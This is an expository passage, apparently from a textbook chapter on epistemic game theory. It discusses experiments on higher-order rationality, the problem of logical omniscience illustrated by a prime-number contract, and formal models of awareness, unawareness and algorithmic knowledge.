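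Kneeland compared two rings that differ only in player 4's payoffs, so that his best action is different in each. A rational player 4 switches actions between the rings. Player 3 should also switch if she is rational and believes that player 4 is rational. Player 2 should switch only if he also believes that player 3 believes this, and player 1 needs one more level of belief. Someone who does not reason that far sees no relevant difference between the rings, and Kneeland assumed that such a person makes the same choice in both. Kneeland's *Supplement to "Identifying Higher-Order Rationality"* (2015) records every subject's actions in eight games, one for each position in each ring.

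| What the subjects' choices showed | Share of subjects |
|---|---|
| Rational | 93% |
| Also believe that others are rational | 71% |
| Also have second-order beliefs that others are rational | 44% |
| Also have at least third-order beliefs that others are rational | 22% |

These figures may explain why people invest in the e-mail game. To conclude that she should stay out after one message, Ann has to be rational and believe that Bob is rational. After two messages she needs the level of reasoning that only 22 per cent of Kneeland's subjects showed, and each further message requires two more levels. Lederman cites several experiments on closely related games in which many people take the risky action after only a few messages.

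A player who stops reasoning early may be unable to go further or may doubt that others will. Chen, Fong and Lin (2023), in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, separated these explanations by having the same subjects play against computers they were told were fully rational and against choices that people had made earlier. Subjects showed higher levels of rationality against the computers, so part of the limit in ordinary experiments comes from doubts about others.

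Chen and colleagues also tested whether a person's level stays the same between ring games and two-player guessing games, in which the best guess is a fixed multiple of the other player's guess. Against computers, about 38 per cent of subjects showed the same level in both kinds of game, 6 percentage points more than the average in simulations that treated the two levels as unrelated. Against human choices, the share was no higher than the simulations predicted. The stability is therefore modest, and it appears only when subjects know how the other player reasons.

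In *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games* (2020), Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues warn that the choice of game can distort a player's measured level of reasoning. Chen and colleagues cite the 2020 paper's finding that levels in ring games and in *beauty contests*, where players try to guess a fraction of the average guess, had a correlation of only 0.10.

Some people do reach the limit of their reasoning ability. According to Chen and colleagues, Jin (2021) found with a sequential version of the ring game that ability limited about half of the subjects at the second and third levels. Bosch-Rosa and Meissner (2020) had each subject play both sides of a two-player beauty contest and collect both payoffs, which removed any doubt about the other player. Still, 69 per cent did not choose the equilibrium.

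## Why players in these models know every logical consequence

Some of Kneeland's subjects stopped reasoning about other people after one or two levels. Kets's type spaces can describe such a player, but the player still draws every logical consequence within her depth of reasoning. Every player in the earlier sections also does this, because logical omniscience follows from the definitions of knowledge and belief.

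### The derivation

A sentence corresponds to an event, the set of states where it is true, so a player knows it when it is true at every state accessible to her. This has three consequences for Ann:

1. A logical truth, such as "the project is good or it is not good", is true at every state. It is therefore true at every accessible state, so Ann knows it.
2. If p entails q, then q is true at every state where p is true. If Ann knows p, then p is true at every accessible state. So q is too, and she knows q.
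3. If Ann knows several sentences that together entail q, all of them are true at every accessible state. So q is too, and she knows q.

The argument does not rely on any property of the accessibility relation, so players remain logically omniscient even if we drop the truth principle or either introspection principle.

Logicians express the same facts with an axiom and a rule of inference. Let K(p) mean that Ann knows p.

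- *The distribution axiom:* if K(p) and K(if p, then q), then K(q).
- *The rule of knowledge generalisation:* if p is a theorem of the logic, then K(p) is a theorem too.

The rule applies only to theorems, so it does not imply that Ann knows every truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives the second consequence above from the rule and the axiom. If "if p, then q" is a theorem, the rule implies that Ann knows it. The axiom then implies that she knows q whenever she knows p.

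Game theorists still build models in which players know every logical consequence of what they know. Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, calls this closure under logical consequence the essential property of knowledge, though he also proves that a player whose knowledge has it cannot know whether she knows everything. Under closure, no one could learn anything by deduction. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience*, points out the absurd result that anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic knows all the theorems that follow from them.

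### Probabilities and common knowledge

Types are logically omniscient in the same way, because their probabilities also apply to sets of states. A logical truth corresponds to the set of all states, which has probability 1. If p entails q, the event q contains the event p, so q is at least as probable as p. If p and q are logically equivalent, they correspond to the same event and so have the same probability. In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella (2007) accept that equivalent sentences have the same objective probability, but not that a person must give them the same probability, since she may not notice that they are equivalent.

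Players in the universal type space are still logically omniscient, because every hierarchy starts from a probability distribution over the states of nature, so no type doubts a logical truth. Common p-belief relaxes only one part of logical omniscience. If Ann gives A and B probability 0.9 each, she may give "A and B" a probability as low as 0.8. She can therefore 0.9-believe each without 0.9-believing both together, but she is still certain of every logical truth.

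Logical truths are also common knowledge. Everyone knows them at every state, so everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. The players' logical ability is common knowledge for the same reason, since at every state each player knows all the consequences of what they know. A type space can include a type of Bob who fails to choose his best reply, and Ann can suspect that he is of this type, but she cannot suspect him of making a mistake in logic.

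### The prime-number contract

Suppose the project is good exactly when a 200-digit number printed in the contract is prime. The seller tossed a coin and printed a prime if it landed heads, or the product of two 100-digit primes if it landed tails. Ann and Bob know all this and read the contract together, but they have no computer.

Before they read what the seller printed, they give the project probability 1/2 of being good, which matches the model. They do not yet know the number, so it is prime in some accessible states and not in others.

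Once Ann and Bob have read the number, the only accessible states are those with that number. If it is prime, it is prime at all of them, because arithmetic is the same at every state. In the model, Ann and Bob are then certain that the project is good, and this is common knowledge. It is an equilibrium for both to invest and gain 1 each. If the number is not prime, they are certain that the project is bad and stay out.

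Real players can't tell by looking whether the number is prime. It has no small divisor whichever way the coin lands, so they still think the project has a 1/2 chance of being good. That is below the 2/3 they need, so both stay out. If the number is prime, each misses out on the gain of 1.

A computer could test the number in a fraction of a second, and a mathematician who had run the test could announce the result. Ann and Bob need this announcement to invest, but it changes nothing in the model because it eliminates no states, unlike the father's announcement to the muddy children, which worked by eliminating one.

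The model also misdescribes disagreement. If Ann has spent an hour on the calculation and Bob has not, they may reasonably hold different probabilities after reading the same page, even if they share a prior and have no private information. In a type space, such a difference can come only from private information or different priors.

A theorist cannot represent the players' uncertainty by adding a possible state in which this same number is not prime, because there is no such state. Halpern and Pucella make this point about a similar case, in which Alice does not know whether a number is prime. The theorist can instead use two states called "good" and "bad" and leave the number out. This correctly predicts that Ann and Bob stay out, but it loses the connection between the digits and the project, so the model cannot explain why a calculation would settle the question without any new evidence.

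### Where the assumption does harm

Players can often be logically omniscient with little computation. Fagin and colleagues describe someone who thinks three states possible and can check whether a given sentence is true at all three. She knows every logical truth, although she may not know which of the sentences she knows are logical truths. Ann can do the same in the postal story by reading down the table. The time this takes grows with the number of states and the length of the sentence. In the contract example, Ann has difficulty even with a single accessible state, because she cannot work out what to write in the column for the project's quality.

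Chess has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Fagin and colleagues point out that a person can know the rules without knowing whether White has a winning strategy, although the rules determine the answer. More generally, Halpern and Pucella ask what players will do if a Nash equilibrium is hard to compute.

Assuming that players know every logical consequence of what they know removes the computational limits that theorists want to study in cryptography. Suppose Ann encrypts the engineer's report before posting it to Bob, and a rival intercepts the letter. The encryption method is public, and only one report could have produced the encrypted text. The report is therefore the same at every state the rival cannot rule out, so in the model she knows what it says. In practice, encryption protects Ann only because the rival can't do the calculation needed to recover the report.

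The problem arises in practice in distributed computing, where engineers design programs that act on what each computer knows. For example, several computers may have to adopt the same decision at the same moment although some of them are faulty. Fagin and colleagues note that the number of states in this task grows exponentially with the number of computers. In some tasks, acting optimally would require a computer to work out facts that no algorithm can find in a reasonable time, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

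### Varieties of logical omniscience

Logical omniscience is a family of conditions, and people can fail them separately. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, and Fagin and colleagues give overlapping lists, which include the following:

| Condition | What it requires | How a person can fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Logical truths | Ann knows every logical truth | The proof is too long for her |
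| Consequence | If she knows p, and p entails q, she knows q | She knows that 113 guests came, but not that the number of guests is prime |
| Equivalence | If she knows p, and p and q are equivalent, she knows q | The sentence q contains a concept she lacks |
| Known implication | If she knows p and "if p, then q", she knows q | She learned the two facts on different days and has not connected them |
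| Conjunction | If she knows p and q separately, she knows "p and q" | As above |
| Disjunction | If she knows p, she knows "p or q" for any q | She has never heard of the subject of q |

The example of the guests comes from *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Hawke, Özgün and Berto, 2019). *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) uses a case adapted from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker to show that someone can know a statement without knowing a logically equivalent one. William III of England knew that his country could avoid a war with France. This is logically equivalent to "England can avoid a war with France, and it either can or cannot avoid a nuclear war with France", but William had no concept of nuclear war.

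Which conditions a remedy must violate depends on the kind of failure it describes. For the prime-number contract, it must violate the conditions on logical truths, consequence and equivalence. It can still satisfy the condition on known implication, because Ann does not know the implication that leads from the digits to the answer. A remedy for missing concepts, the subject of the next section, must also violate the condition on disjunction, but it too can satisfy the one on known implication.

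A player who knows p and "if p, then q" but doesn't put them together needs a different remedy. The theorist must drop either the condition that players know the conjunction of any facts they know, or the condition that they know whatever follows from a single fact they know. If both conditions held, she would know the conjunction of p and "if p, then q", and therefore q.

Any remedy that represents knowledge by events keeps the condition on equivalence. Fagin and colleagues describe models that list the events a player knows at each state, and every other condition can fail in these models. But if the number in the contract is prime, "this number is prime" and "7 is prime" are true at the same states, so they are the same event and Ann cannot know one without the other. To describe her as knowing only one, a theorist has to distinguish sentences as well as events or admit states where arithmetic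 fails.

### Three defences of the assumption

Hintikka recognised in *Knowledge and Belief* that someone who knows p may fail to see that p entails q. He proposed that the logic describes what a person is committed to. Suppose Ann says that she knows a number's digits but not whether it is prime. Hintikka calls her statement *indefensible* if someone could prove to her, by an argument she would accept, that the number is prime. She would be irrational to keep making the statement after hearing the proof.

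The philosopher Roderick Chisholm objected that Ann's statement may be true, and that the only fault, if any, is her failure to calculate. Jago adds that the definition of "indefensible" does not match Hintikka's logic. Almost everyone would accept that nothing can be red all over and green all over at once, but this is not a theorem of the logic. Conversely, some logical consequences are too long for anyone to read, and some logicians reject the classical rules that others would use to prove them. If "indefensible" means only that a proof exists, the definition matches the logic but merely restates the rule that Hintikka was trying to justify.

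Smithies (2015), in *Ideal rationality and logical omniscience*, makes the bolder claim that rationality itself requires logical omniscience, and that our ordinary judgements of what is rational support this. The contract example makes this hard to accept. Someone who feels certain on a hunch that the number is prime, and happens to be right, has the belief that omniscience requires. But Ann, who keeps her probability at 1/2 until somebody does the calculation, seems more rational.

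The second defence is that the models describe *implicit knowledge*, which is everything that follows from a player's information. *Explicit knowledge* is what the player has grasped. Rasmussen (2015), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*, credits the distinction to Hector Levesque and describes explicit knowledge as the kind that people can act on and use to answer questions. Fagin and colleagues rely on this defence when they model networks of computers. The designer ascribes knowledge to the computers, and nobody expects them to work it out.

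Treating the players' knowledge as implicit is consistent, but a theory of games has to predict what players do. Ann implicitly knows whether the number is prime, which does not help her decide whether to invest. A theorist who judges her choice by her implicit knowledge would call it irrational to stay out of a good project when Bob will invest, even though staying out is sensible.

Hawke and colleagues also doubt that people could always come to know what they implicitly know. In their example, Beth knows Theorem 1 because a reliable tutor told her so. A professor who is usually right has told her, mistakenly, that Theorem 2 is true. She then proves that the two theorems contradict each other. Together, Theorem 1 and her proof entail that Theorem 2 is false, but she reasonably suspects that the tutor was wrong and stops believing Theorem 1. By reasoning correctly, she has lost her knowledge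 of Theorem 1 without coming to know that Theorem 2 is false.

The third defence is that logical omniscience is a simplification, like the frictionless surfaces of physics. Nobody yet has a replacement that keeps the models as simple. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that standard Bayesian models treat all of a person's information as instantly accessible. He thinks a realistic model should drop this assumption, ideally without depending on details of how the mind stores information, but he is not sure that such a model exists.

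A simplification of this kind is useful when the real case is close to the ideal one or when the theorist can correct for the difference. The postal story meets this condition. In the prime-number contract, however, the model changes Ann's probability from 1/2 to 0 or 1, which can reverse her choice. For cryptography, the comparison with friction undermines the defence, because cryptography depends on computational difficulty as brakes depend on friction.

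### What a remedy has to achieve

A model can easily avoid logical omniscience by letting each player know any arbitrary set of sentences. Such a player might know that it is snowing and that it is cold whenever it snows, yet never be able to conclude that it is cold. Players like this would be useless in game theory, where Bob has to work out Ann's posterior and compare it with 2/3.

Rasmussen therefore requires two things of any remedy. The players' knowledge must not be automatically closed under any rule of logic, however simple. But a player who knows the premises of a valid inference and the rule it uses must be able to draw the conclusion, given enough time and memory. Hawke and colleagues also set two limits, but they think that some consequences need no inference. Nobody can know that Jones is horrendously late without knowing that Jones is late, because the second fact is part of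 the first. In their view, everyone's knowledge therefore obeys a few simple rules.

Rasmussen, following Jens Christian Bjerring and Jago, shows that players who know all the easy consequences of what they know must also know the hard ones. Any proof consists of short, easy steps. If Ann always knows whatever follows by one easy step from what she already knows, she knows the result of the first step, therefore that of the second, and so on to the end of the proof. She would then know whether the number in the contract is prime, because trying one divisor after another would settle it. Each division is easy, but in practice there are far too many for her ever to finish.

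A theorist might instead let Ann know everything within ten easy steps of what she has read. This avoids omniscience, but she then fails to draw conclusions that are eleven steps away, even though each is only one easy step from something she knows.

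## Awareness: limiting what a player can think about

A player may miss a consequence of what she knows because she never thinks of it. The computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern modeled this formally in 1988. They kept the states and accessibility relations and added to each state a set of sentences that the player is *aware* of there. As before, a player *implicitly* knows a sentence if it is true at every state she cannot rule out. She *explicitly* knows it if she implicitly knows it and it is in her awareness set.

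Suppose the number in the contract is prime. Once Ann has read the contract, the sentence "this number is prime" is true at every state she cannot rule out, so she implicitly knows it. If the sentence is outside her awareness set, she does not explicitly know it. She can still explicitly know that 7 is prime, although the two sentences are true at exactly the same states. When the mathematician announces the result, the theorist adds the sentence to Ann's set, and she then explicitly knows it, even though the announcement eliminates no states.

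This works only if "aware" has an unusual meaning. In the everyday sense, Ann is aware of the sentence because she has read the contract and wonders whether the number is prime. If her set contained everything she had in mind, she would again know the answer. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (Fritz and Lederman, 2016) quotes another meaning, suggested by Fagin and Halpern, in which a player is aware of a sentence if she can compute whether it is true within some limit of time or memory. The sentence is then outside Ann's set until somebody does the calculation.

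An awareness set alone is not enough for game theorists, because Ann compares a probability with 2/3. The set removes her explicit knowledge that the project is good but does not give her the probability of 1/2 that makes her stay out. Her accessible states still imply a probability of 1, so the theorist has to add the 1/2 separately.

### Conditions on the awareness set

If a player's awareness set can be anything, the player may miss even the simplest consequences, so theorists restrict it. One restriction requires the set to contain every part of any sentence in it. If Ann explicitly knows p and "if p, then q", both sentences are in her set. Since q is part of the second sentence, q must be in the set too. She also knows q implicitly, so she knows it explicitly.

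A stronger restriction gives her a *fixed vocabulary*. The theorist chooses some basic sentences, and her set contains everything that she can build from them with "not", "and", "knows" and "is aware of". The conditions from the previous section then fare as follows:

| Condition | Any set | Set closed under parts | Fixed vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical truths | can fail | can fail | fails only for sentences outside the vocabulary |
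| Consequence | can fail | can fail | fails only for sentences outside the vocabulary |
| Equivalence | can fail | can fail | fails only for sentences outside the vocabulary |
| Known implication | can fail | holds | holds |
| Conjunction | can fail | can fail | holds |
| Disjunction | can fail | can fail | fails only for sentences outside the vocabulary |

Even the assumption that a player who is aware of a sentence is also aware of its parts is doubtful if awareness means being able to compute whether a sentence is true. Fagin and Halpern noted that someone may reject a very long sentence because they see it has the form "r and not r", without being able to work out whether r is true.

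A fixed vocabulary cannot describe Ann's position in the prime-number contract. If "this number is prime" is a basic sentence that she lacks, she cannot wonder about it. If it is instead built from sentences about which numbers divide which, she understands all of those sentences, so "this number is prime" is in her set and she knows whether it is true.

### Objections to the awareness set

The theorist chooses Ann's awareness set by hand, and can make her explicitly know any selection of the sentences she implicitly knows. The model therefore records which consequences she misses but does not predict them. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, makes a similar complaint about models that merely list the events a player is unaware of at each state. A time limit on Ann's calculations would determine the set, but the explanation would then come from an account of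 computation.

In *Unawareness* (2014), Schipper objects to the concept of implicit knowledge. Claiming to know something implicitly but not explicitly would be like Newton saying that he knew the theory of relativity but was not aware of it. Some theorists describe implicit knowledge as what a player would know if she were aware of the matter. Schipper replies that becoming aware may also change her information, so she might then know something else. He grants that the objection is weaker when the model is meant for people who reason imperfectly, since they may not be entirely unaware of what they miss.

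The definition can also attribute too much knowledge to players. Ann is certainly aware of the sentence "the project is good", and she implicitly knows it if the number is prime. The theorist must therefore keep this sentence out of her awareness set as well, or she will explicitly know that the project is good but not that the number is prime.

*A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic* (Kubono and Tojo, 2025) illustrates the same fault with two students who must say whether an angle in a diagram is 30 degrees. Both have learned the three facts about triangles that the proof requires, but one does not have the second fact in mind and cannot finish the proof. Both implicitly know the answer, and both are aware of the sentence "the angle is 30 degrees" because the question contains it. By Fagin and Halpern's definition, both therefore explicitly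 know it, including the student who cannot finish the proof.

Kubono and Tojo's remedy adds a second kind of link, which joins states that differ only in sentences the player is unaware of. To know a sentence explicitly, she must be aware of it, and it must be true at every state she can reach by combining these links with her ordinary ones. The second student cannot tell the actual state from one in which the missing step is false. Nothing in that state would rule out a different angle, so she does not know the answer.

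This requires states in which a result of geometry is false. The logic allows them because facts about triangles are ordinary sentences in it, not logical truths. The remedy does not carry over to the contract, because this number is prime in every possible state. Kubono and Tojo also set aside the chess player who knows all the rules and overlooks a checkmate, because her difficulty, like Ann's, is the size of the search.

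### Why one state space is not enough

Economists usually call someone unaware of a possibility when it has not occurred to them at all. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, mention a man who has a house built and fails to foresee that city regulations will forbid the driveway where he wants it. He does not know that they will forbid it, and he does not know that he doesn't know, so he lacks negative introspection. Economists had hoped to describe such people with accessibility relations that do not partition the states.

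The careless Ann of an earlier section seems to be an example of unawareness. When no letter comes, she cannot rule out any of w1, w2 and w3. At w2 and w3 she does not know that a letter came, and she does not know that she doesn't know it.

Dekel and colleagues showed that this approach fails. Write K(E) for the event that the player knows E, U(E) for the event that she is unaware of E, and ¬ for "not". They proposed three conditions on unawareness:

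- *Plausibility:* a player who is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that she does not know E.
- *KU introspection:* a player never knows, of a particular event E, that she is unaware of it. She may know that there is something she is unaware of.
- *AU introspection:* a player who is unaware of E is also unaware of the event U(E).

Any accessibility relation also guarantees *necessitation*, which means that at every state the player knows the event Ω that contains all the states. Together the four conditions leave her unaware of nothing:

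1. Suppose Ann is unaware of E at some state. By AU introspection, she is unaware of U(E) there.
2. By plausibility, applied to U(E), she does not know that she does not know U(E).
3. By KU introspection, she does not know U(E) at any state, so "she does not know U(E)" is the event Ω.
4. She therefore does not know Ω, which contradicts necessitation.

In symbols, U(E) ⊆ UU(E) ⊆ ¬K¬KU(E) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅.

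The careless Ann violates AU introspection. If she is unaware of the letter at w2 and w3, her unawareness is the event {w2, w3}. She never knows this event, so the event that she doesn't know it is Ω, which she does know. Plausibility then implies that she is aware of her own unawareness of the letter, which is absurd if she has not thought of a letter.

Dropping necessitation is not enough. If a player who knows an event also knows every event that contains it, then a player who knows anything knows Ω. By the first three steps, a player who is unaware of even one event would then know nothing. Schipper adds that the result also applies to Harsanyi's type spaces, because every type is certain of Ω.

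### Which condition to give up

Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, attributes the problem to necessitation. He argues that negative introspection implies necessitation and fails whenever a player is unaware of something, so necessitation must fail then too. This does not follow, because necessitation holds for the careless Ann, who knows Ω at every state but lacks negative introspection.

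Rathke (2024), in *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness*, instead assumes that an unaware player has no accessible states. Under the usual definition she would then know every event, because the empty set is a subset of every event. Rathke therefore also requires at least one accessible state for knowledge. This removes the contradiction, but a player with no accessible states then knows nothing and is unaware of every event. The model therefore cannot describe an investor who is unaware of a lawsuit but knows the price.

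In the 2026 paper, Rathke drops necessitation but keeps the truth principle and closure under consequence. Let N be the event that the player does not know Ω. By the truth principle, she can know N only where N occurs. By closure, she can know N only where she knows Ω, and N does not occur there, so she never knows N. A player who learns something new can know that she did not know everything before, but not whether she does now. Because of closure, she still knows every consequence of what she knows.

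Holliday rejects plausibility as too strong. Ann cannot know that "Bob has invested and Ann does not know it", because knowing the first half would make the second half false. She therefore fails to know this event at every state, so her not knowing it is the event Ω, which she knows. Plausibility then implies that she is aware of the original event. But she may know Ω only as "it is raining or it is not raining", and knowing an event under one description does not require having thought of the others. Holliday therefore requires a player who is unaware of E not to know that she does not know E only if she knows E at some state. Nobody ever knows U(E), so the second step of the proof no longer works.

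Holliday's own model has *partial* states, which leave some questions open and which other states refine. For the careless Ann we can use three states. The first settles nothing, the second refines it by adding that a letter came, and the third refines it by adding that none did. Ann is aware of all three if a letter came, but only of the first if none did. To be aware of an event, she must be able to divide each state she is aware of into a part where the event occurs and a part where it does not, and be aware of both parts. If no letter came, she cannot divide the first state, so she is unaware of the letter and, for the same reason, unaware of her unawareness.

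Awareness is separate from knowledge here. Some theorists define unawareness as not knowing something and not knowing that one doesn't know it. By that definition, an investor who wrongly thinks he knows that a firm is profitable is unaware of its profitability, even if he often thinks about it.

Fritz and Lederman ask where the three conditions have to hold, rather than starting by rejecting any of them. A theorist adds some states only to describe what a player cannot rule out. For example, a model of rational players who doubt each other's rationality must contain states where players are irrational, even though the theorist does not predict irrational play. The arguments for the three conditions concern only the situations that the theorist wants to describe. Fritz and Lederman give a three-state model in which all three conditions hold at the state representing the actual situation,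 necessitation holds everywhere, and the player is unaware of something.

They then raise a harder problem. Suppose a player who is aware of "E and F" is aware of both E and F, and a player who is aware of "not E" is aware of E. If she is aware of at least one event E, she is aware of Ω, because E is the same event as "E and Ω". She is then aware of the empty event, because Ω is the same event as "not the empty event". For any event F, the empty event is the same event as "the empty event and F", so she is aware of every event.

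Fritz and Lederman reply that "aware" has several meanings, including attending to something, having the concepts to think of it, and being able to process a sentence. Someone who can process the sentence "p and q" can plausibly process each part. But a person with no concept of a black hole can think of the impossible event that there is a sheep and there is no sheep. This is the same event as there being a black hole and there being no black hole, so the principle about conjunctions fails when "aware" means having the concepts. Fritz and Lederman also doubt that the plausibility principle holds for attention, because most people know that there are more than four stars without attending to the question.

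In some models, a player's awareness at each state is a partition of all the states, and she is aware of an event exactly when it is made up of whole cells of that partition. This makes the theory simple, but the player still knows every event that follows from what she knows, even one she is not aware of.

### Richer and poorer vocabularies

Dekel and colleagues had suggested that the states in a player's mind should leave out whatever she is unaware of. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) developed this into a model for any number of players. The model has a family of state spaces, ordered by how much their vocabularies can express. Each state in a richer space has a counterpart in every poorer one, with the extra details deleted. The states a player considers possible all lie in a single space, which may be poorer than the one containing the true state.

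An event consists of some states in one space together with all their more detailed versions in richer spaces. Its negation consists of the other states in that space and their more detailed versions. A state whose vocabulary cannot express the event belongs to neither the event nor its negation.

We can adapt their example to use only two spaces. A seller offers Ann a share in a firm for 100. The share is worth 90 if there is a lawsuit against the firm and 100 otherwise. The seller thinks a lawsuit has probability 1/2, while Ann has never thought of one. The richer space has the states "lawsuit" and "no lawsuit", and the poorer space has one state, "plain", whose description doesn't mention lawsuits.

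| State | Worth of the share | The seller cannot rule out | Ann cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| lawsuit | 90 | lawsuit, no lawsuit | plain |
| no lawsuit | 100 | lawsuit, no lawsuit | plain |
| plain | 100 | plain | plain |

The event that Ann does not know there is a lawsuit consists of the two richer states. She does not know this event either, because her only accessible state, "plain", is outside it. She is therefore unaware of the lawsuit at both richer states. The seller knows that she is unaware, because she is unaware at both of the states he cannot rule out.

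The proof of Dekel and colleagues now fails at its third step. Ann never knows that she is unaware of the lawsuit. But the event that she does not know this contains only the two richer states, so she can fail to know that event and still know others. All three conditions on unawareness hold. A weaker principle replaces necessitation. Under it, a player knows the trivial truths of a vocabulary, such as "there is a lawsuit or there is not", exactly when she is aware of what the vocabulary expresses.

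Within her vocabulary, Ann reasons as well as any player in a partition model. She knows every consequence of what she knows that she can express, and if she is aware of an event but doesn't know it, she knows that she doesn't know it. She is like a player with a fixed vocabulary of sentences, except that the model uses events instead of sentences.

### Trade, common knowledge and types

Heifetz and colleagues define common knowledge as before, by repeating "everyone knows". Only events that everyone is aware of can be common knowledge. If all the players are aware of an event, they are also all aware that everyone is aware of it, and so on without end, so common awareness requires only that everyone be aware of the event.

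At a price of 100, the seller expects the share to be worth 95 and so expects to gain 5 by selling. Ann thinks the share is worth exactly 100, so she is indifferent, and she thinks the seller is too. Both are willing to trade at all three states, so their willingness is common knowledge. In a partition model, the no-trade theorem would then require both to be indifferent, but here the seller expects a strict gain. At a price of 98, Ann would like to buy, but she could not explain why the seller would accept 98 for a share she thinks they both value at 100.

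In the full example of Heifetz and colleagues, both sides expect to gain. Ann is aware of a possible innovation that would add 10 to the share's worth, and the seller is not. She values the share at 100 or 110 and he values it at 90 or 100, while each thinks that the other values it at exactly 100. The model needs four spaces, including one without the lawsuit or the innovation. Each player needs that space to represent the other's view. It is common knowledge that both are willing to trade, but not that both expect to gain.

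If a theorist merged the spaces into one and kept the same accessible states, trade would still be possible, but Ann would rule out the true state at "lawsuit". She would have a false belief instead of an incomplete description, and the impossibility result would apply again.

The two-space example also works with types if each type's probabilities cover only states described in one vocabulary. The seller's actual type gives probability 1/2 to each of the richer states and is certain that Ann has not thought of a lawsuit. Ann's type is certain that the state is "plain" and that the seller has not thought of a lawsuit either, so the model must include a second type of seller who exists only in her mind. A single prior that gives each richer state probability 1/2 produces all these beliefs, because both states become "plain" when the lawsuit is deleted from their descriptions, which gives "plain"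 probability 1. The trade therefore does not depend on different priors.

Holliday sketches how to add probabilities to partial states in a similar way, by attaching them only to events the player is aware of. Fritz and Lederman apply the idea to type spaces like those of Kets, in which players reason to a limited depth. Such a player may not be attending to questions about higher-order beliefs.

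Fritz and Lederman also construct a trade under a common prior within a single state space. An asset pays 1, 5, 7, 5 and 1 in five equally likely states, and its price is 4. At each of the three middle states, Ann knows which state has occurred. At the first state she considers the first three states possible, and at the last state she considers the last three possible, so in both cases she expects the asset to pay 13/3. She therefore wants to buy at every state. Bob learns nothing, so he expects 3.8 and always wants to sell. Ann overpays at the first and last states because she does not reflect that she would have recognised a middle state. The careless Ann makes the same kind of mistake about the missing letter. The trade therefore comes from a failure of introspection and would be possible even if Ann were aware of every event.

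### Unawareness of theorems

In *Unawareness of Theorems*, Galanis (2011) considers a player who misses an answer to a question that she is aware of. In an example from a Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes and Watson both wonder whether there was an intruder in a stable. The dog there did not bark, and Holmes knows that it would have barked at an intruder, so he knows that there was none. Watson had the same evidence but has not thought of the dog. He does not know whether there was an intruder, and he is certain that Holmes does not know either.

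The model of Heifetz and colleagues cannot represent this combination. In that model, Watson's picture of Holmes must be Holmes's actual knowledge with the details about the dog deleted. The states "the dog barked and there was no intruder" and "the dog was silent and there was no intruder" both reduce to "there was no intruder". Holmes can tell whether there was an intruder if the dog was silent, but not if it barked. In the reduced state, he would have to both know and not know.

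Galanis therefore gives each vocabulary its own account of what every player knows. In Watson's vocabulary Holmes never knows whether there was an intruder, and in the richer one he sometimes does. Under a principle called *Awareness Leads to Knowledge*, a richer vocabulary attributes at least as much knowledge to a player as a poorer one. Watson can therefore err only by overestimating other people's ignorance, and he cannot detect these errors with his own concepts.

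The agreement theorem then holds only for posteriors on the players' shared state space. A player who knows a theorem that the others have never thought of may privately hold a different posterior. The others cannot take it into account, so the players can agree to disagree and can trade.

Of the models based on events, this one comes closest to describing someone who misses a consequence, because Watson has the evidence and understands the question. But he lacks the premise that the dog barks at intruders. This is a fact about the dog, and it holds throughout the model only because the theorist has excluded the state where it fails. As soon as Holmes mentions the dog, Watson draws the conclusion. Telling Ann about divisors would not help her in this way, because she already has every concept that the calculation uses.

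If a model limits Ann's vocabulary, either of sentences or of events, she would know whether the number is prime as soon as she could understand the question. If the model instead lets her be aware of any set of sentences, she can be unsure, but only because the theorist has decided, sentence by sentence, what she has worked out.

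## Listed sentences, knowledge algorithms and impossible worlds

A theorist can also leave out accessible states and specify, sentence by sentence, what Ann has worked out. In the *syntactic approach*, each state comes with a list of sentences for each player, and a player knows exactly the sentences on her list.

In the prime-number contract, Ann's list can contain the number's digits and the sentence "if this number is prime, the project is good", but neither "this number is prime" nor "the project is good". When the mathematician announces that the number is prime, the theorist adds "this number is prime" to Ann's list. The theorist must add "the project is good" separately, because nothing in the approach makes Ann combine the announcement with the terms of the contract. Every logical omniscience condition in the earlier table can fail, including the one on equivalence.

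A theorist must already know everything that Ann knows to write the list, so the model can't help work out what she knows. Halpern and Pucella, who compare this approach with awareness and the two other remedies below, agree with Fagin and colleagues that a list merely represents knowledge. In 1986, Kurt Konolige generated the lists by starting with a few sentences and adding whatever follows from them by a fixed set of rules, which may be too weak to yield every consequence. Suppose Ann's rules let her combine p with "if p, then q" but do not cover division. She then concludes that the project is good only when she hears the announcement.

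### Knowledge as the answers of a procedure

*Algorithmic knowledge*, which Halpern, Moses and Moshe Vardi introduced in 1994, generalises Konolige's idea. The player has a procedure that returns "yes", "no" or "?" for any sentence, and she knows the sentences for which it returns "yes". The procedure is *sound* if it returns "yes" only for sentences that are true at every state she cannot rule out, and "no" only for sentences that are false at one or more of these states. A "no" therefore means that she does not know the sentence, though it may still be true. A sound procedure may return "?" for any sentence.

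Suppose Ann tries every divisor from 2 to 1,000. If she finds one that works, her procedure returns "yes" for "this number is not prime". Otherwise it returns "?" for both that sentence and "this number is prime". The number in the contract has no divisor in that range, so she gets "?" for both. A computer's primality test would return "yes" for one of the two sentences from the same digits. If Ann's procedure instead returned "yes" for "this number is prime" after ten divisors failed, it would not be sound, because she could "know" that a product of two large primes is prime.

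This approach suits cryptography, where assuming logical omniscience caused the most trouble. If a rival intercepts Ann's encrypted report, the theorist can give the rival a procedure that splits messages into parts and decrypts any part for which the rival has the key. Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described attackers this way in 1983. The rival knows the report's contents only if she has the key.

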